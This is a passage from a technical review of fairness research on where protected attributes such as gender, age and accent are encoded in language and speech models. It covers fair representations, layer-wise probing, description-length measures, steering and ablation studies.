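Shi and colleagues tried to achieve lasting fairness by removing protected-attribute information from the representation. Their method puts a small trainable network between a frozen model and the classification head, then trains the network and the head on the task with a penalty on distance covariance. This measure of dependence is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent, so unlike a linear probe, it also responds to nonlinear relationships.

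They then discarded the trained classification head and fitted a new one without any fairness penalty. For predicting occupations from BERT's representation of biographies, with gender as the attribute, they report:

| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | Score distribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 79.8% | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| Fair representation, original classification head | 77.9% | 9.0 | 6.2 |
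| Fair representation, new classification head | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.8 |

Almost all of the reduction in the true positive rate gap remained with the new classification head, unlike the reduction in Orgad and colleagues' subsampled model. The improvement in the last column, which measures how far apart the distributions of women's and men's scores are, was small to begin with and disappeared with the new head.

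BERT stayed frozen, so all the cleaning happened above its twelve layers. Protecting against this kind of retraining evidently did not require changing those layers. But the protection lasts only as long as the new classification head uses the cleaned representation. A developer who went back to BERT's own output would have the original gender information again.

Shi and colleagues also proved a limit on how much unfairness a new classification head can reintroduce. For two groups that make up shares p and q of the population,

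gap in average score ≤ M / (2pq) × dependence

where the dependence is the square root of their penalty and M limits how sharply the classifier can respond to small differences in the representation. For groups of equal size, 1/(2pq) is 2. If one group is only 10% of the population, it is about 5.6, so the same remaining dependence permits a gap nearly three times as large. A very sensitive classifier can also turn a tiny trace of gender into a large gap. The experiments did not test the numerical bound.

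Whether a representation counts as clean also depends on how hard someone tries to extract the attribute. FairNVT, for example, adds random noise to the part of the representation that carries the attribute. Tang and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer that predicted whether a person was smiling. A probe could identify gender from the final representation only 52% of the time. When they averaged the noisy part over 50 runs on the same image, most of the noise cancelled out and the probe's accuracy rose to 92.5%.

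They also tested a fairness penalty without the noise and the separate attribute branch. The penalty alone reduced the equalized-odds gap from 5.2 to 1.4 percentage points, while the full method reduced it to 2.5. The penalty also did slightly better on this measure when predicting whether a person had a big nose, with age as the attribute. Its gap was 9.9 points, compared with 11.1 for the full method. The full method was more accurate on both tasks. These experiments trained adapters throughout the transformer, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the classification head. But they are another case where predictions could be made more equal without hiding the attribute from a probe.

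### No representation is safe in every population

A change in the population is a harder problem than a new classification head. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee statistical parity in every population, even if each person's correct label stays the same. Only a representation that is identical for everybody can guarantee it. A similar result holds for equalized odds across all possible later tasks.

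Suppose, for example, that the representation is a single number, 1 for people who pause often when they speak and 0 for everyone else. At one clinic, half of the women and half of the men pause often, so the number is independent of gender. A classifier that flags people who pause often flags 50% of each group. At another clinic the women are older, and 70% of them pause often, compared with 50% of the men. The same classifier now has a gap of 0.20 between the groups' flag rates, although neither the encoder nor the classification head has changed.

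This is consistent with the guarantee Shi and colleagues proved, which applies to the population where they measured the dependence. But it means masking deeper layers can't keep a classifier fair under every shift either. The most a developer can do is identify likely shifts, such as a different ratio of dementia between women and men, and test the classifier on data that reproduce them.

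## The depths at which an attribute can be read

Sheng and colleagues looked for gender by recording which weights changed during training. Probing is more direct. It tests, layer by layer, whether a small classifier can recover the attribute from the activations, without changing the model's weights. The resulting depth profile shows where the classifier can recover the attribute, which is not enough to establish where to mask.

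### Training a probe at each layer

For gender in BERT-base, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the model and run it on texts labelled with the speaker's gender.
2. At one layer, save a vector of 768 numbers for each text. This can be the classification token's vector or the average over all the tokens.
3. Train a probe to predict gender from these vectors. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a single weighted sum.
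4. Test the probe on texts from people who are not in its training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at every other layer, with a new probe each time.

This gives thirteen scores, one for the embeddings and one for each of the twelve layers.

When a probe's score rises with depth, gender has become easier to extract, or attention has moved it into the vector that the probe uses. The upper layers do not contain more gender information than the lower ones. Each layer computes its output only from the output of the layer below, so the full set of token vectors can lose information about the speaker from one layer to the next but cannot gain any.

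### Control tasks

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limitations of probing. A basic one is that a high score may reflect what the probe itself learned rather than what the representation makes easy to find.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to check this. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

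| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. A depth profile for gender could mislead in the same way, since a probe in the lower layers might do well just by recognising names.

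A comparable control for gender would assign each speaker a label by coin flip and use it for all of that speaker's transcripts. If a probe can predict the label on new transcripts from the same speakers, it is using features that identify individual speakers. This would be a risk with the Carolinas interviews if any speaker's transcripts were split between the training and test data.

Shuffling the labels of individual texts is a much weaker control. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had the language model Gemma-3-4b write 270 academic introductions in the persona of a British or a Chinese academic. At layer 18, a linear probe identified the nationality with an accuracy of 0.968, compared with 0.499 when the labels were shuffled. They report the difference, 0.469, as selectivity. But shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries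 over to new texts, so any probe would score about 0.5 on them, however much it could memorise, and the difference only measures how far the probe's accuracy is above chance.

Jackson and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in the generated texts, and it did no better than guessing. So the activations contained information that the choice of words did not reveal. This is not very surprising, because the prompt stated the nationality and attention can carry it forward to every word the model generates.

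A probe can also be too weak. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested whether several kinds of classifier could identify a patient's race from image embeddings. Comparing each image with its nearest neighbours gave almost random results for nearly all the models. A linear probe failed on some models where a small multilayer network worked. A low score therefore shows only that the probe used could not find the attribute.

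### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that includes how hard it is to extract an attribute. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of 1,000 people, but only Alice has their gender labels, each of which takes one of two values. She can send Bob the labels in 1,000 bits, one per person. If a shared probe gives a person's correct label probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits instead.

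In the online version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. For K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | representations, probe trained so far)

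The compression score compares this with sending every label at full cost:

compression = n log₂ K / L

Here is an example with invented probabilities for two layers:

| People | Layer A: probability of correct label | Bits | Layer B: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100.0 | no probe yet | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32.2 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30.4 | 0.70 | 102.9 |
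| 401–1,000 | 0.95 | 44.4 | 0.95 | 44.4 |
| Total | | 207.0 | | 321.0 |

The compression is 4.8 for layer A and 3.1 for layer B, where 1 would mean that the probe did not shorten the encoding of the gender labels at all. The two probes perform equally well by the last block of examples, but the probe on layer A learns to predict gender from fewer examples.

Voita and Titov found cases where accuracy was misleading and compression was not. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on random control labels but 93.7% on real parts of speech. Compression was correctly higher for the real labels, at 29.5 compared with 16.9. When they gave random weights to all of ELMo above the embeddings, accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while compression fell from 58.8 to 38.5.

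Compression depends on the number of examples and how researchers divide them into blocks, so Orgad and colleagues' scores for RoBERTa, for instance, are not comparable with those from other studies.

### Gender in pretrained text encoders

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured compression at every layer of BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and a newer encoder, JINA Embeddings. They used a data set of 396,347 short biographies, labelled with the person's gender. (Their formula for compression is upside down, but the scores make sense only with Voita and Titov's version.)

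They conclude that gender information is concentrated in the initial and final layers, although the initial concentration depends on the model. Compression was high from the first layer in BERT-large but not in BERT-base. It then fell until close to the top of the network, where it was lower than in a network with random weights, before rising steeply to its highest value at the final layer in every model.

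The middle layers must retain gender despite the dip, because the final layer could not recover it if they discarded it. The peak may come from pre-training, in which BERT and RoBERTa learn to predict hidden words. The top of the network needs gender in an accessible form to fill a gap with "she" or "he".

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then tested four debiasing methods:

- Counterfactual data augmentation changes gendered words in the training text.
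- ADELE trains small adapters on text changed in this way.
- The dropout method disables more of the network at random during training.
- Orthogonal projection removes components related to gender from the intermediate representations.

Only counterfactual data augmentation during the original pre-training greatly lowered the compression profile. In BERT-large, it reduced the final layer's compression from 23.08 to 11.98, while applying it after pre-training reduced compression only to 20.34. Dropout after pre-training raised BERT-base's compression from 23.47 to 24.63. ADELE and dropout during pre-training had mixed results, and orthogonal projection was ineffective. Yet nearly all the debiased models did better than the originals on at least two of three bias benchmarks. As in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, behavior could improve while gender stayed easy to extract.

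Fine-tuning on occupation prediction had a larger effect than most of the debiasing methods. It reduced compression substantially in all three models tested, especially in the final layers, and often to below that of a network with random weights. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may therefore come from the classification head. But the head gets all its information about a person from the encoder, so if it treats women and men differently, the representation must still contain gender or something correlated with it.

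### Writing style and names

Biographies usually make gender explicit. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) compared explicit and implicit gender cues in the language model Llama-3.2-3B. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. For the implicit cue, they had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One used features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other avoided them and was more direct. For the explicit cue, they added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name.

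A linear probe on the averaged token vectors distinguished the two styles with 0.962 accuracy at layer 1 and 0.988 at layer 5, and its accuracy stayed above 0.96 up to the last of the 28 layers. For the gender of the name, accuracy peaked at only 0.717, also at layer 5.

Averaging probably explains part of this difference. Stylistic features are spread over the whole request, whereas a name is only one or two tokens, so the average dilutes it. A probe on the name's own token might do much better. The style probe also had an easy task, because it could use any pattern in GPT-4's output that distinguished the two kinds of rewriting.

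Probe accuracy at layer 0, the token embeddings, was about 0.50 for both cues. This is odd, because averaged word embeddings should already reveal whether a text contains "maybe" and "we". The jump to 0.962 at layer 1 may therefore come more from how the probe handled the embeddings than from anything layer 1 does.

The cues are less concentrated in ordinary conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) probed Gemma and Llama models for attributes of real users, including age, gender and ethnicity. The probes generally beat simple baselines only in some later layers.

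### Sex, age and accent in speech

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, probed three speech recognition models with 24 layers each: Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. They used volunteer recordings from Mozilla Common Voice, with no speaker in both the training and test sets. At each layer, they averaged each clip's activations over time and trained a linear probe on the averages.

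For comparison, *Beyond Transcription* (2025) probed the encoder of a larger Whisper model for speaker gender, and *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) examined a language model that processes audio without a separate speech encoder.

The table shows where each attribute was easiest to read. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is averaged here so that each group counts equally.

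| Attribute | Model | Read-out | Best layer | Score there | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, biographies | BERT-base | Compression | Final | 23.5 | 1 | Zakizadeh and Pilehvar |
| Gender, biographies | BERT-large | Compression | Final | 23.1 | 1 | Zakizadeh and Pilehvar |
| Gender-associated style | Llama-3.2-3B | Linear, accuracy | 5 of 28 | 0.988 | 0.50 | Van Koevering and Field |
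| Gender of sign-off name | Llama-3.2-3B | Linear, accuracy | 5 of 28 | 0.717 | 0.50 | Van Koevering and Field |
| Nationality of persona | Gemma-3-4b | Linear, accuracy | 18 of 35 | 0.968 | 0.50 | Jackson and colleagues |
| Speaker sex | Whisper-medium | Linear, F1 | 9 of 24 | 0.941 | 0.50 | Bourrel and colleagues |
| Speaker sex | HuBERT-large | Linear, F1 | 12 of 24 | 0.939 | 0.50 | Bourrel and colleagues |
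| Speaker sex | Wav2Vec2-large | Linear, F1 | 10 of 24 | 0.924 | 0.50 | Bourrel and colleagues |
| Speaker gender | Whisper-large-v3 | Linear, accuracy | 25 of 32 | 0.946 | about 0.50 | *Beyond Transcription* |
| Age, five groups | Whisper-medium | Linear, F1 | 13 of 24 | 0.397 | 0.20 | Bourrel and colleagues |
| Age, five groups | HuBERT-large | Linear, F1 | 8 of 24 | 0.375 | 0.20 | Bourrel and colleagues |
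| Age, five groups | Wav2Vec2-large | Linear, F1 | 6 of 24 | 0.354 | 0.20 | Bourrel and colleagues |
| Accent, five groups | Whisper-medium | Linear, F1 | 17 of 24 | 0.696 | 0.19 | Bourrel and colleagues |
| Accent, five groups | HuBERT-large | Linear, F1 | 13 of 24 | 0.649 | 0.19 | Bourrel and colleagues |
| Accent, five groups | Wav2Vec2-large | Linear, F1 | 11 of 24 | 0.544 | 0.19 | Bourrel and colleagues |

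No single depth is best for reading protected attributes in general. Even for one attribute, a speaker's sex, the best depth was a little over a third of the way up Whisper-medium and more than three quarters of the way up Whisper-large-v3, though the studies also used different data.

Accent was easiest to read at a later layer than sex in all three of Bourrel and colleagues' models. The encoder-free model showed the same order, with sex peaking at layer 8 and dialect region at layer 10. Pitch, which helps to distinguish many men's and women's voices, was easiest to read at layer 4 in the same study. Recognising an accent depends more on which sounds a speaker uses in which words, so it may take more processing.

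Reporting only the best layer also makes the profiles seem sharper than they are. In the encoder-free model, speaker identity was easiest to read at layer 6, but scores were close to their peak from about layer 3 to layer 8. The speaker's sex remained easy to read up to the final layer.

### Gender within a single layer

Attributes are spread within layers as well as across them. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books and collected its final-layer vectors for gendered words, such as those for "man" and "woman". A linear classifier using all 768 numbers in each vector identified a word's gender with an accuracy of just over 0.92. They put all occurrences of a word in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising words.

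The best single number, at position 211, gave an accuracy of about 0.77. When Klein and colleagues removed it and used the other 767, accuracy stayed above 0.92. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also found that information about race and ethnicity was spread across many internal units in language models.

If gender information is as spread out in the dementia classifier as it is in the Dutch model, masking 15% of the classification head will leave much of it able to affect the decision.

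### Readable attributes that the model may not use

Training can leave an attribute easy to read even when the task does not require it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as verb tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both.

A protected attribute can change a model's internal state with little effect on its output. In Van Koevering and Field's experiment, a probe could detect the gender of the sign-off name, but the name's gender had virtually no effect on what the models wrote. Responses were generally simpler and less formal, however, when the request's writing style had features associated with women. Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences in grammar or tone between the full texts that Gemma wrote as a British and as a Chinese academic,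 despite the probe's accuracy of 0.968. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that stating a user's race or gender changed a model's internal estimate of the user's expertise but largely left its answers unchanged.

These comparisons depend on what the researchers measured in the output, so they could have missed a subtler difference. Changing the attribute inside the model is a stronger test.

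### Steering speech models toward another group

All three models make more transcription errors for some groups than for others. Bourrel and colleagues tested whether steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, could reduce the errors by making the activations of a group with more errors resemble those of a group with fewer.

In the simplest version, they computed the average activation of each group at one layer and subtracted one from the other:

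v = average(group with fewer errors) − average(group with more errors)

They then scaled this vector to a chosen strength and added it at that layer, at every moment of each recording from the group with more errors. In another version, they took the direction from a probe's weights. They used probes at the later layers to check whether the change persisted, and the word error rate to check whether it helped.

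After trying many settings, they reran 22 of them with careful comparisons. These are four of the results. The third column shows how many of the steered group's clips a probe assigned to the other group, just after the steered layer:

| Model | Steering | Assigned to other group | Change in word error rate | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Men toward women | 5.5% → 99.9% | −0.24 points | 0.76 points |
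| HuBERT | Teenagers toward people in their forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | −0.44 points | 9.87 points |
| HuBERT | Native Spanish speakers toward native English speakers | 2.8% → 47.2% | −0.68 points | 8.66 points |
| Wav2Vec2 | Men toward women | 8.1% → 99.9% | +0.12 points | 3.55 points |

Steering changed the probes' predictions dramatically but had very little effect on the errors. No setting reduced a group's word error rate by more than 0.7 points, and only nine of the 22 settings had reasonably clear evidence of any reduction. In Whisper, steering closed almost a third of the gap, but the gap was tiny to begin with. The largest absolute reduction, for the native Spanish speakers, came with the smallest shift in the probe's predictions and was measured on only 36 recordings.

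In Wav2Vec2, the change had almost disappeared by the final layer, where the probe assigned 40.6% of the steered clips to women, compared with 39.7% without steering. In Whisper, the change lasted to the final layer, where the probe assigned 96.5% of the steered clips to women, and the word error rate still hardly changed.

A layer's probe accuracy did not reliably predict how well steering would work there, either. For sex in Whisper, the probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. Across layers, the correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was almost zero. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the probe was most accurate at layer 13 while steering worked best at layer 12.

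This does not prove that the models ignore sex, age and accent. A constant vector is a crude way to change a voice, and some of the gap may come from poor recordings or harder sentences. Bourrel and colleagues also did not test random vectors of the same size, so even the small improvements may have little to do with the attribute. But the experiment shows that a method can make a probe output almost any prediction without making the model fairer, so a developer who judged the Wav2Vec2 intervention by the nearest probe would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

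### Readable, faithful and used

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) adds faithfulness as a property between being readable and being used. A model's representation of demographic groups is faithful if groups with similar opinions are close together in it and groups with different opinions are far apart. A probe can identify every group correctly even when the representation is not faithful.

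He tested the language model Mistral-7B on 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as people aged 18–29 who are Democrats. For each pair of groups he computed two distances:

1. In the real world, how much their answers differed in surveys by the Pew Research Center, averaged over up to 300 questions.
2. In the model, how much the activations differed when a prompt described a person from one group or the other.

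Fidelity is the rank correlation between the model's distances and the surveys' distances. It is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Robbani computed it at 1,089 places in the network: the residual stream at 33 depths, the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads and those of the 32 feed-forward blocks.

With so many attention heads and points in the residual stream to test, some would score well by luck. The best place was therefore chosen using part of the data (either some of the prompt wordings or half of the groups), and its fidelity was measured on the rest. The best attention head usually scored higher than the best point in the residual stream, perhaps because the stream sums the outputs of many components, which dilutes the signal. Attention head 16 in layer 11 was somewhat faithful for all six combinations of attributes.

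To see whether the model used this information, Robbani ran it on a question with one group's description in the prompt. At a token describing the group, he then replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in one layer with those from another group's prompt. If the layer matters, the predicted answers should move toward the second group's real answers. He repeated this at each of the 32 layers, with 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair for each combination of attributes.

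The p-values below are the probability of an effect at least this large if the replacement made no difference. Those for the best layer take into account that it was the best of 32:

| Attributes | Fidelity on held-out data | p, best layer | p, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.27 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
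| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

No combination had a statistically significant effect at its best layer. Robbani had also singled out layer 11 before the sweep, and at that layer the combination of race and ideology had a clear effect, although its fidelity was among the lowest. The combination of education and income had almost the highest fidelity but no clear effect at any layer.

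Replacing the entire description of the person in the prompt, without intervening inside the network, moved the predicted answers toward the new group's real answers by an average of 0.004. The model's total error was about 0.37 on the same scale, so the shift was under 2% of the error. For an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the shift was 3.9%.

Because the whole description had so small an effect, the sweep could not have found a large effect at any single layer. The sample was also small, at twelve pairs per combination, and other layers may have compensated for the one Robbani changed. The sweep is therefore better evidence that fidelity does not predict use than that any particular layer is unimportant.

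Reading the activations directly also had limited success. A probe on attention head 16 in layer 11 came 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. But for both combinations where Robbani gives the comparison, the average answer of the other groups was closer still, even though that average does not depend on which group is answering. The probe apparently learned a lot about the questions but very little about how the groups differed on each one.

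These results should not reassure someone who fine-tunes a classifier on skewed data. Mistral's training did not particularly favor answering survey questions as a given group would, but training a dementia classifier does favor using gender if gender helps predict the label in the training data.

### Choosing where to mask

A depth profile describes activations, so it does not directly show which weights to mask. At layer 5, a probe reads the sum of what the embeddings and the first five layers have added to the residual stream. If the profile peaks there, most of the gender information may still come from the embeddings or earlier layers, so setting layer 5's weights to zero could leave most of it in place. A sudden rise between two layers is a better clue, because the upper layer must have made the attribute easier to read, though it may only have rearranged information that was already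 there.

A developer also has to measure the profile on the fine-tuned model. In the pretrained encoders that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested, gender was easiest to extract from the top layers, and fine-tuning removed much of that peak. A developer who relied on the pretrained profile would therefore mask the layers where fine-tuning had changed the profile most.

Probes are more useful for checking whether a mask worked than for deciding where to apply it. If the goal is to remove the attribute from the representation, the developer can probe the vector that enters the classification head before and after masking. This requires training a new probe after masking, since the old one may fail just because the activations have shifted. For equal predictions, the developer needs to measure the gap in false positive rates instead of relying on a probe.

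Even a basic profile would be hard to obtain for the dementia classifier. DementiaBank has only 98 healthy speakers, and a linear probe with 768 weights can almost always separate 98 vectors perfectly, whatever their labels. The probe's accuracy would therefore be informative only on held-out speakers. Holding out a fifth of them would give a test set of about 20, so one extra mistake would lower the accuracy by five percentage points. Repeating the test on different splits would help a little, but the differences between neighbouring layers would probably still be mostly noise.

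## Ablating layers and attention heads to find what the model uses

A probe can detect an attribute that the model doesn't use. Ablation is a better test of use because it disables part of the network to see what changes. Robbani's layer-by-layer replacement of attention outputs and the weight masks in the dementia studies were both ablations.

Researchers who use ablation and related methods disagree about which layers hold gender information. They have found it in the first layers of GPT-2, in the last layers of an image model and in no particular layer of BERT. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models, but much of it comes from the methods.

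### Ways to disable a component

Ablating one component at a time shows whether the model depends on it while everything else still works. This can miss components that duplicate each other. Suppose a dementia classifier has two attention heads, A and B, that can each pass on the speaker's gender:

| Disabled | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| A | 0.15 |
| B | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.05 |

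If two attention heads can substitute for each other, neither seems to matter when ablated alone. Cumulative ablation reveals their effect but attributes all of it to whichever head is removed second. It also removes more of the network at every step, which makes the results hard to interpret, as with the Extended Confounding Filter. Testing every pair would help, but BERT-base has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

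Researchers must also decide what to put in place of the component's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but it removes both the differences between inputs and whatever the component adds to all of them. If an attention head adds 1.2 to the average woman's dementia score and 0.8 to the average man's, zeroing it removes the difference of 0.4 but also lowers every score by about 1. The classifier then flags fewer people, which can by itself narrow the gap between women and men.

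Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average, which is 1.0 here if there are equal numbers of women and men. This removes only the differences between people, so it is a cleaner test of whether the model uses them. It cannot detect a component that the network depends on but whose output is nearly the same for everyone.

A third option is to replace the component's output with its output on another input, such as the same sentence with the gender changed. This tests whether the effect of that change passes through the component.

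Some of these operations are equivalent to weight masks. Zeroing an attention head's output in BERT-base has the same effect as zeroing its 49,152 weights in W_O. Mean ablation is the same mask plus a constant. Copying from another input has no equivalent mask, because the copied values depend on the input. A mask that removes 15% of a layer's weights weakens many units without fully disabling any of them, so it cannot show what a single unit does.

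With any of these methods, a narrower gap shows that the component contributed to the gap in that model and on that data, but the component may not represent gender. For example, disabling a component that detects hesitations could narrow the gap if healthy women and men hesitate at different rates.

### Removing part of an attention head's output

An attention head can have several functions, so disabling all of it may remove more than intended. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) compared zeroing whole heads with removing only part of their output in four small language models. Jahan selected the 20 heads to which the models' predictions of "he" and "she" were most sensitive. The partial method removes the component of each head's output along the four directions in which that output changes most when "he" becomes "she".

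Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The pronoun gap is 100 times the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences:

| Model | Perplexity: original | Zeroed | Directions removed | Pronoun gap: original | Zeroed | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 |
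| DistilBERT | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 |
| GPT-2 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 |

Removing a few directions did much less damage than zeroing and reduced the gap by a similar amount in three of the four models. The methods selected mostly the same attention heads, so most of the difference probably comes from the operation rather than the choice of heads.

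This gap can also shrink because the model is damaged. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" are 0.60 and 0.20, the difference is 0.40. If damage halves both, the difference falls to 0.20, although "he" is still three times as likely. In DistilGPT-2, zeroing more than doubled the perplexity, so damage may explain part of the decrease. Jahan also used the same sentences to choose the attention heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and did not try disabling random attention heads.

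### BERT: no layer stands out

Leteno and colleagues concluded that no specific layer of BERT produces gender bias. They based this on comparing each layer's attention weights and output vectors between models they fine-tuned on gender-balanced biographies and models they fine-tuned on imbalanced ones, rather than on disabling layers.

If the imbalance had affected one layer in particular, a balanced and an imbalanced model should differ more at that layer than two balanced or two imbalanced models do. The mixed pairs differed slightly more, but the extra difference was not significant and was similar at every layer. In every comparison, the differences were largest near the top, where fine-tuning changes BERT most.

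So the imbalance left no distinctive trace in any one layer. But a small change in a layer can have a large effect on decisions, and comparing activations would not reveal that effect. The comparison also cannot detect bias from pre-training, since both kinds of model start with it.

Leteno and colleagues ran twelve ablations, each zeroing the attention weights of the same-numbered attention head in all twelve layers at once, such as the third head of every layer. Heads with the same number in different layers are otherwise unrelated. Because each ablation affected every layer, the experiment could not compare layers or isolate the effect of a single head.

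Across the 28 occupations, the difference between the fairest and least fair of the twelve results was largest for rare occupations with a strong gender imbalance, which also have the noisiest results. Paralegals make up 0.44% of the 217,197 biographies and 84% of them are women, so a test set with 30% of the data would include at most about 45 male paralegals. The best and worst of twelve results from such a small group can be far apart even if the ablations have no real effect.

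When Leteno and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again, different attention heads mattered. This could be noise, or the model may really use different heads after each round of fine-tuning. In either case, a list of biased heads from one fine-tuned BERT would be of little use for another. ModDiffy's subnetworks also had few weights in common from one training run to the next.

### GPT-2: the first layers

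Causal mediation analysis works by copying activations between inputs. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied it to GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The engineer said that". They measured the ratio

y = p(she) / p(he)

for the next word, then replaced "engineer" with a word that has an explicit gender, such as "woman". The total effect is the relative change in the ratio:

total effect = (y_woman − y_engineer) / y_engineer

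A neuron's indirect effect is the relative change in y when the prompt still contains "engineer" but the neuron takes the value it has for "woman". Its direct effect is the relative change in y when the prompt contains "woman" but the neuron keeps its value for "engineer". Suppose y is 0.25 for "engineer" and 5 for "woman", so the total effect is 5/0.25 − 1 = 19. If copying one neuron's value from the "woman" prompt raises y from 0.25 to 0.30, its indirect effect is 0.30/0.25 − 1 = 0.2.

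The indirect effects of the top 2.5% of neurons, ranked by effect size, were concentrated in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as one of them. Neurons in these layers also changed most when Jeoung and Diesner debiased or fine-tuned the model.

The choice of prompts may explain much of this. The prompts differ in one word, so at the input to the first layer the whole difference is in that word's vector. In later layers, attention spreads the difference to later tokens, and each neuron may carry a smaller part of it. The lowest layers also have to register that "woman" refers to a female person, however the model uses this afterwards. The result is good evidence about where explicit gender enters GPT-2, but weaker evidence about where the model forms a stereotype about engineers.

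The most influential attention heads were less consistent in location. They were in layer 0 of the original model, layers 1 and 5 after training on text with swapped genders, and layer 10 after fine-tuning to detect toxic comments.

That fine-tuning also reduced the average total effect from 2.87 to 0.12, which Jeoung and Diesner interpret as a possible debiasing effect. But a total effect of 0.12 means changing "engineer" to "woman" raised the ratio of "she" to "he" by only 12% on average. If the word "woman" hardly affects a model's pronoun predictions, the model has probably just become worse at predicting text.

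### Llama and Qwen: early peaks that depend on the data

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for gender information in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 (28 layers). A neuron in this study is one of the numbers between a block's expansion and its reduction. The selected neurons were clearly more active for one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) than for the other two.

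They used two data sets. Each sentence in InclusiveGender has one gendered or neutral term, such as "actress", and a matching pronoun. GCGender is smaller, and its sentences describe people with adjectives that are often associated with one gender. The table compares the selected neurons' depths with an even spread over the layers, which are numbered from zero:

| Model | Data | Layers 0–5 | If even | Layers 26 and up | If even |
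|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | InclusiveGender | 47.3% | 18.8% | 12.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | GCGender | 41.1% | 18.8% | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | InclusiveGender | 78.4% | 21.4% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | GCGender | 90.8% | 21.4% | 4.3% | 7.1% |

All four profiles peak in the early layers, but with GCGender, Llama's has a second, equally large peak in the top layers. The profile also depends on how the neurons are selected. On the GCGender sentences, an older method called LAPE placed 41.9% of Qwen's gender neurons in layers 16 to 25, compared with 1.9% for You and colleagues' method.

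These percentages count neurons that respond to gender, so they resemble a probe's depth profile more than an ablation result. You et al. also disabled neurons, but at all depths together. They switched off the neurons for two gender categories and asked the models to rewrite sentences in the third.

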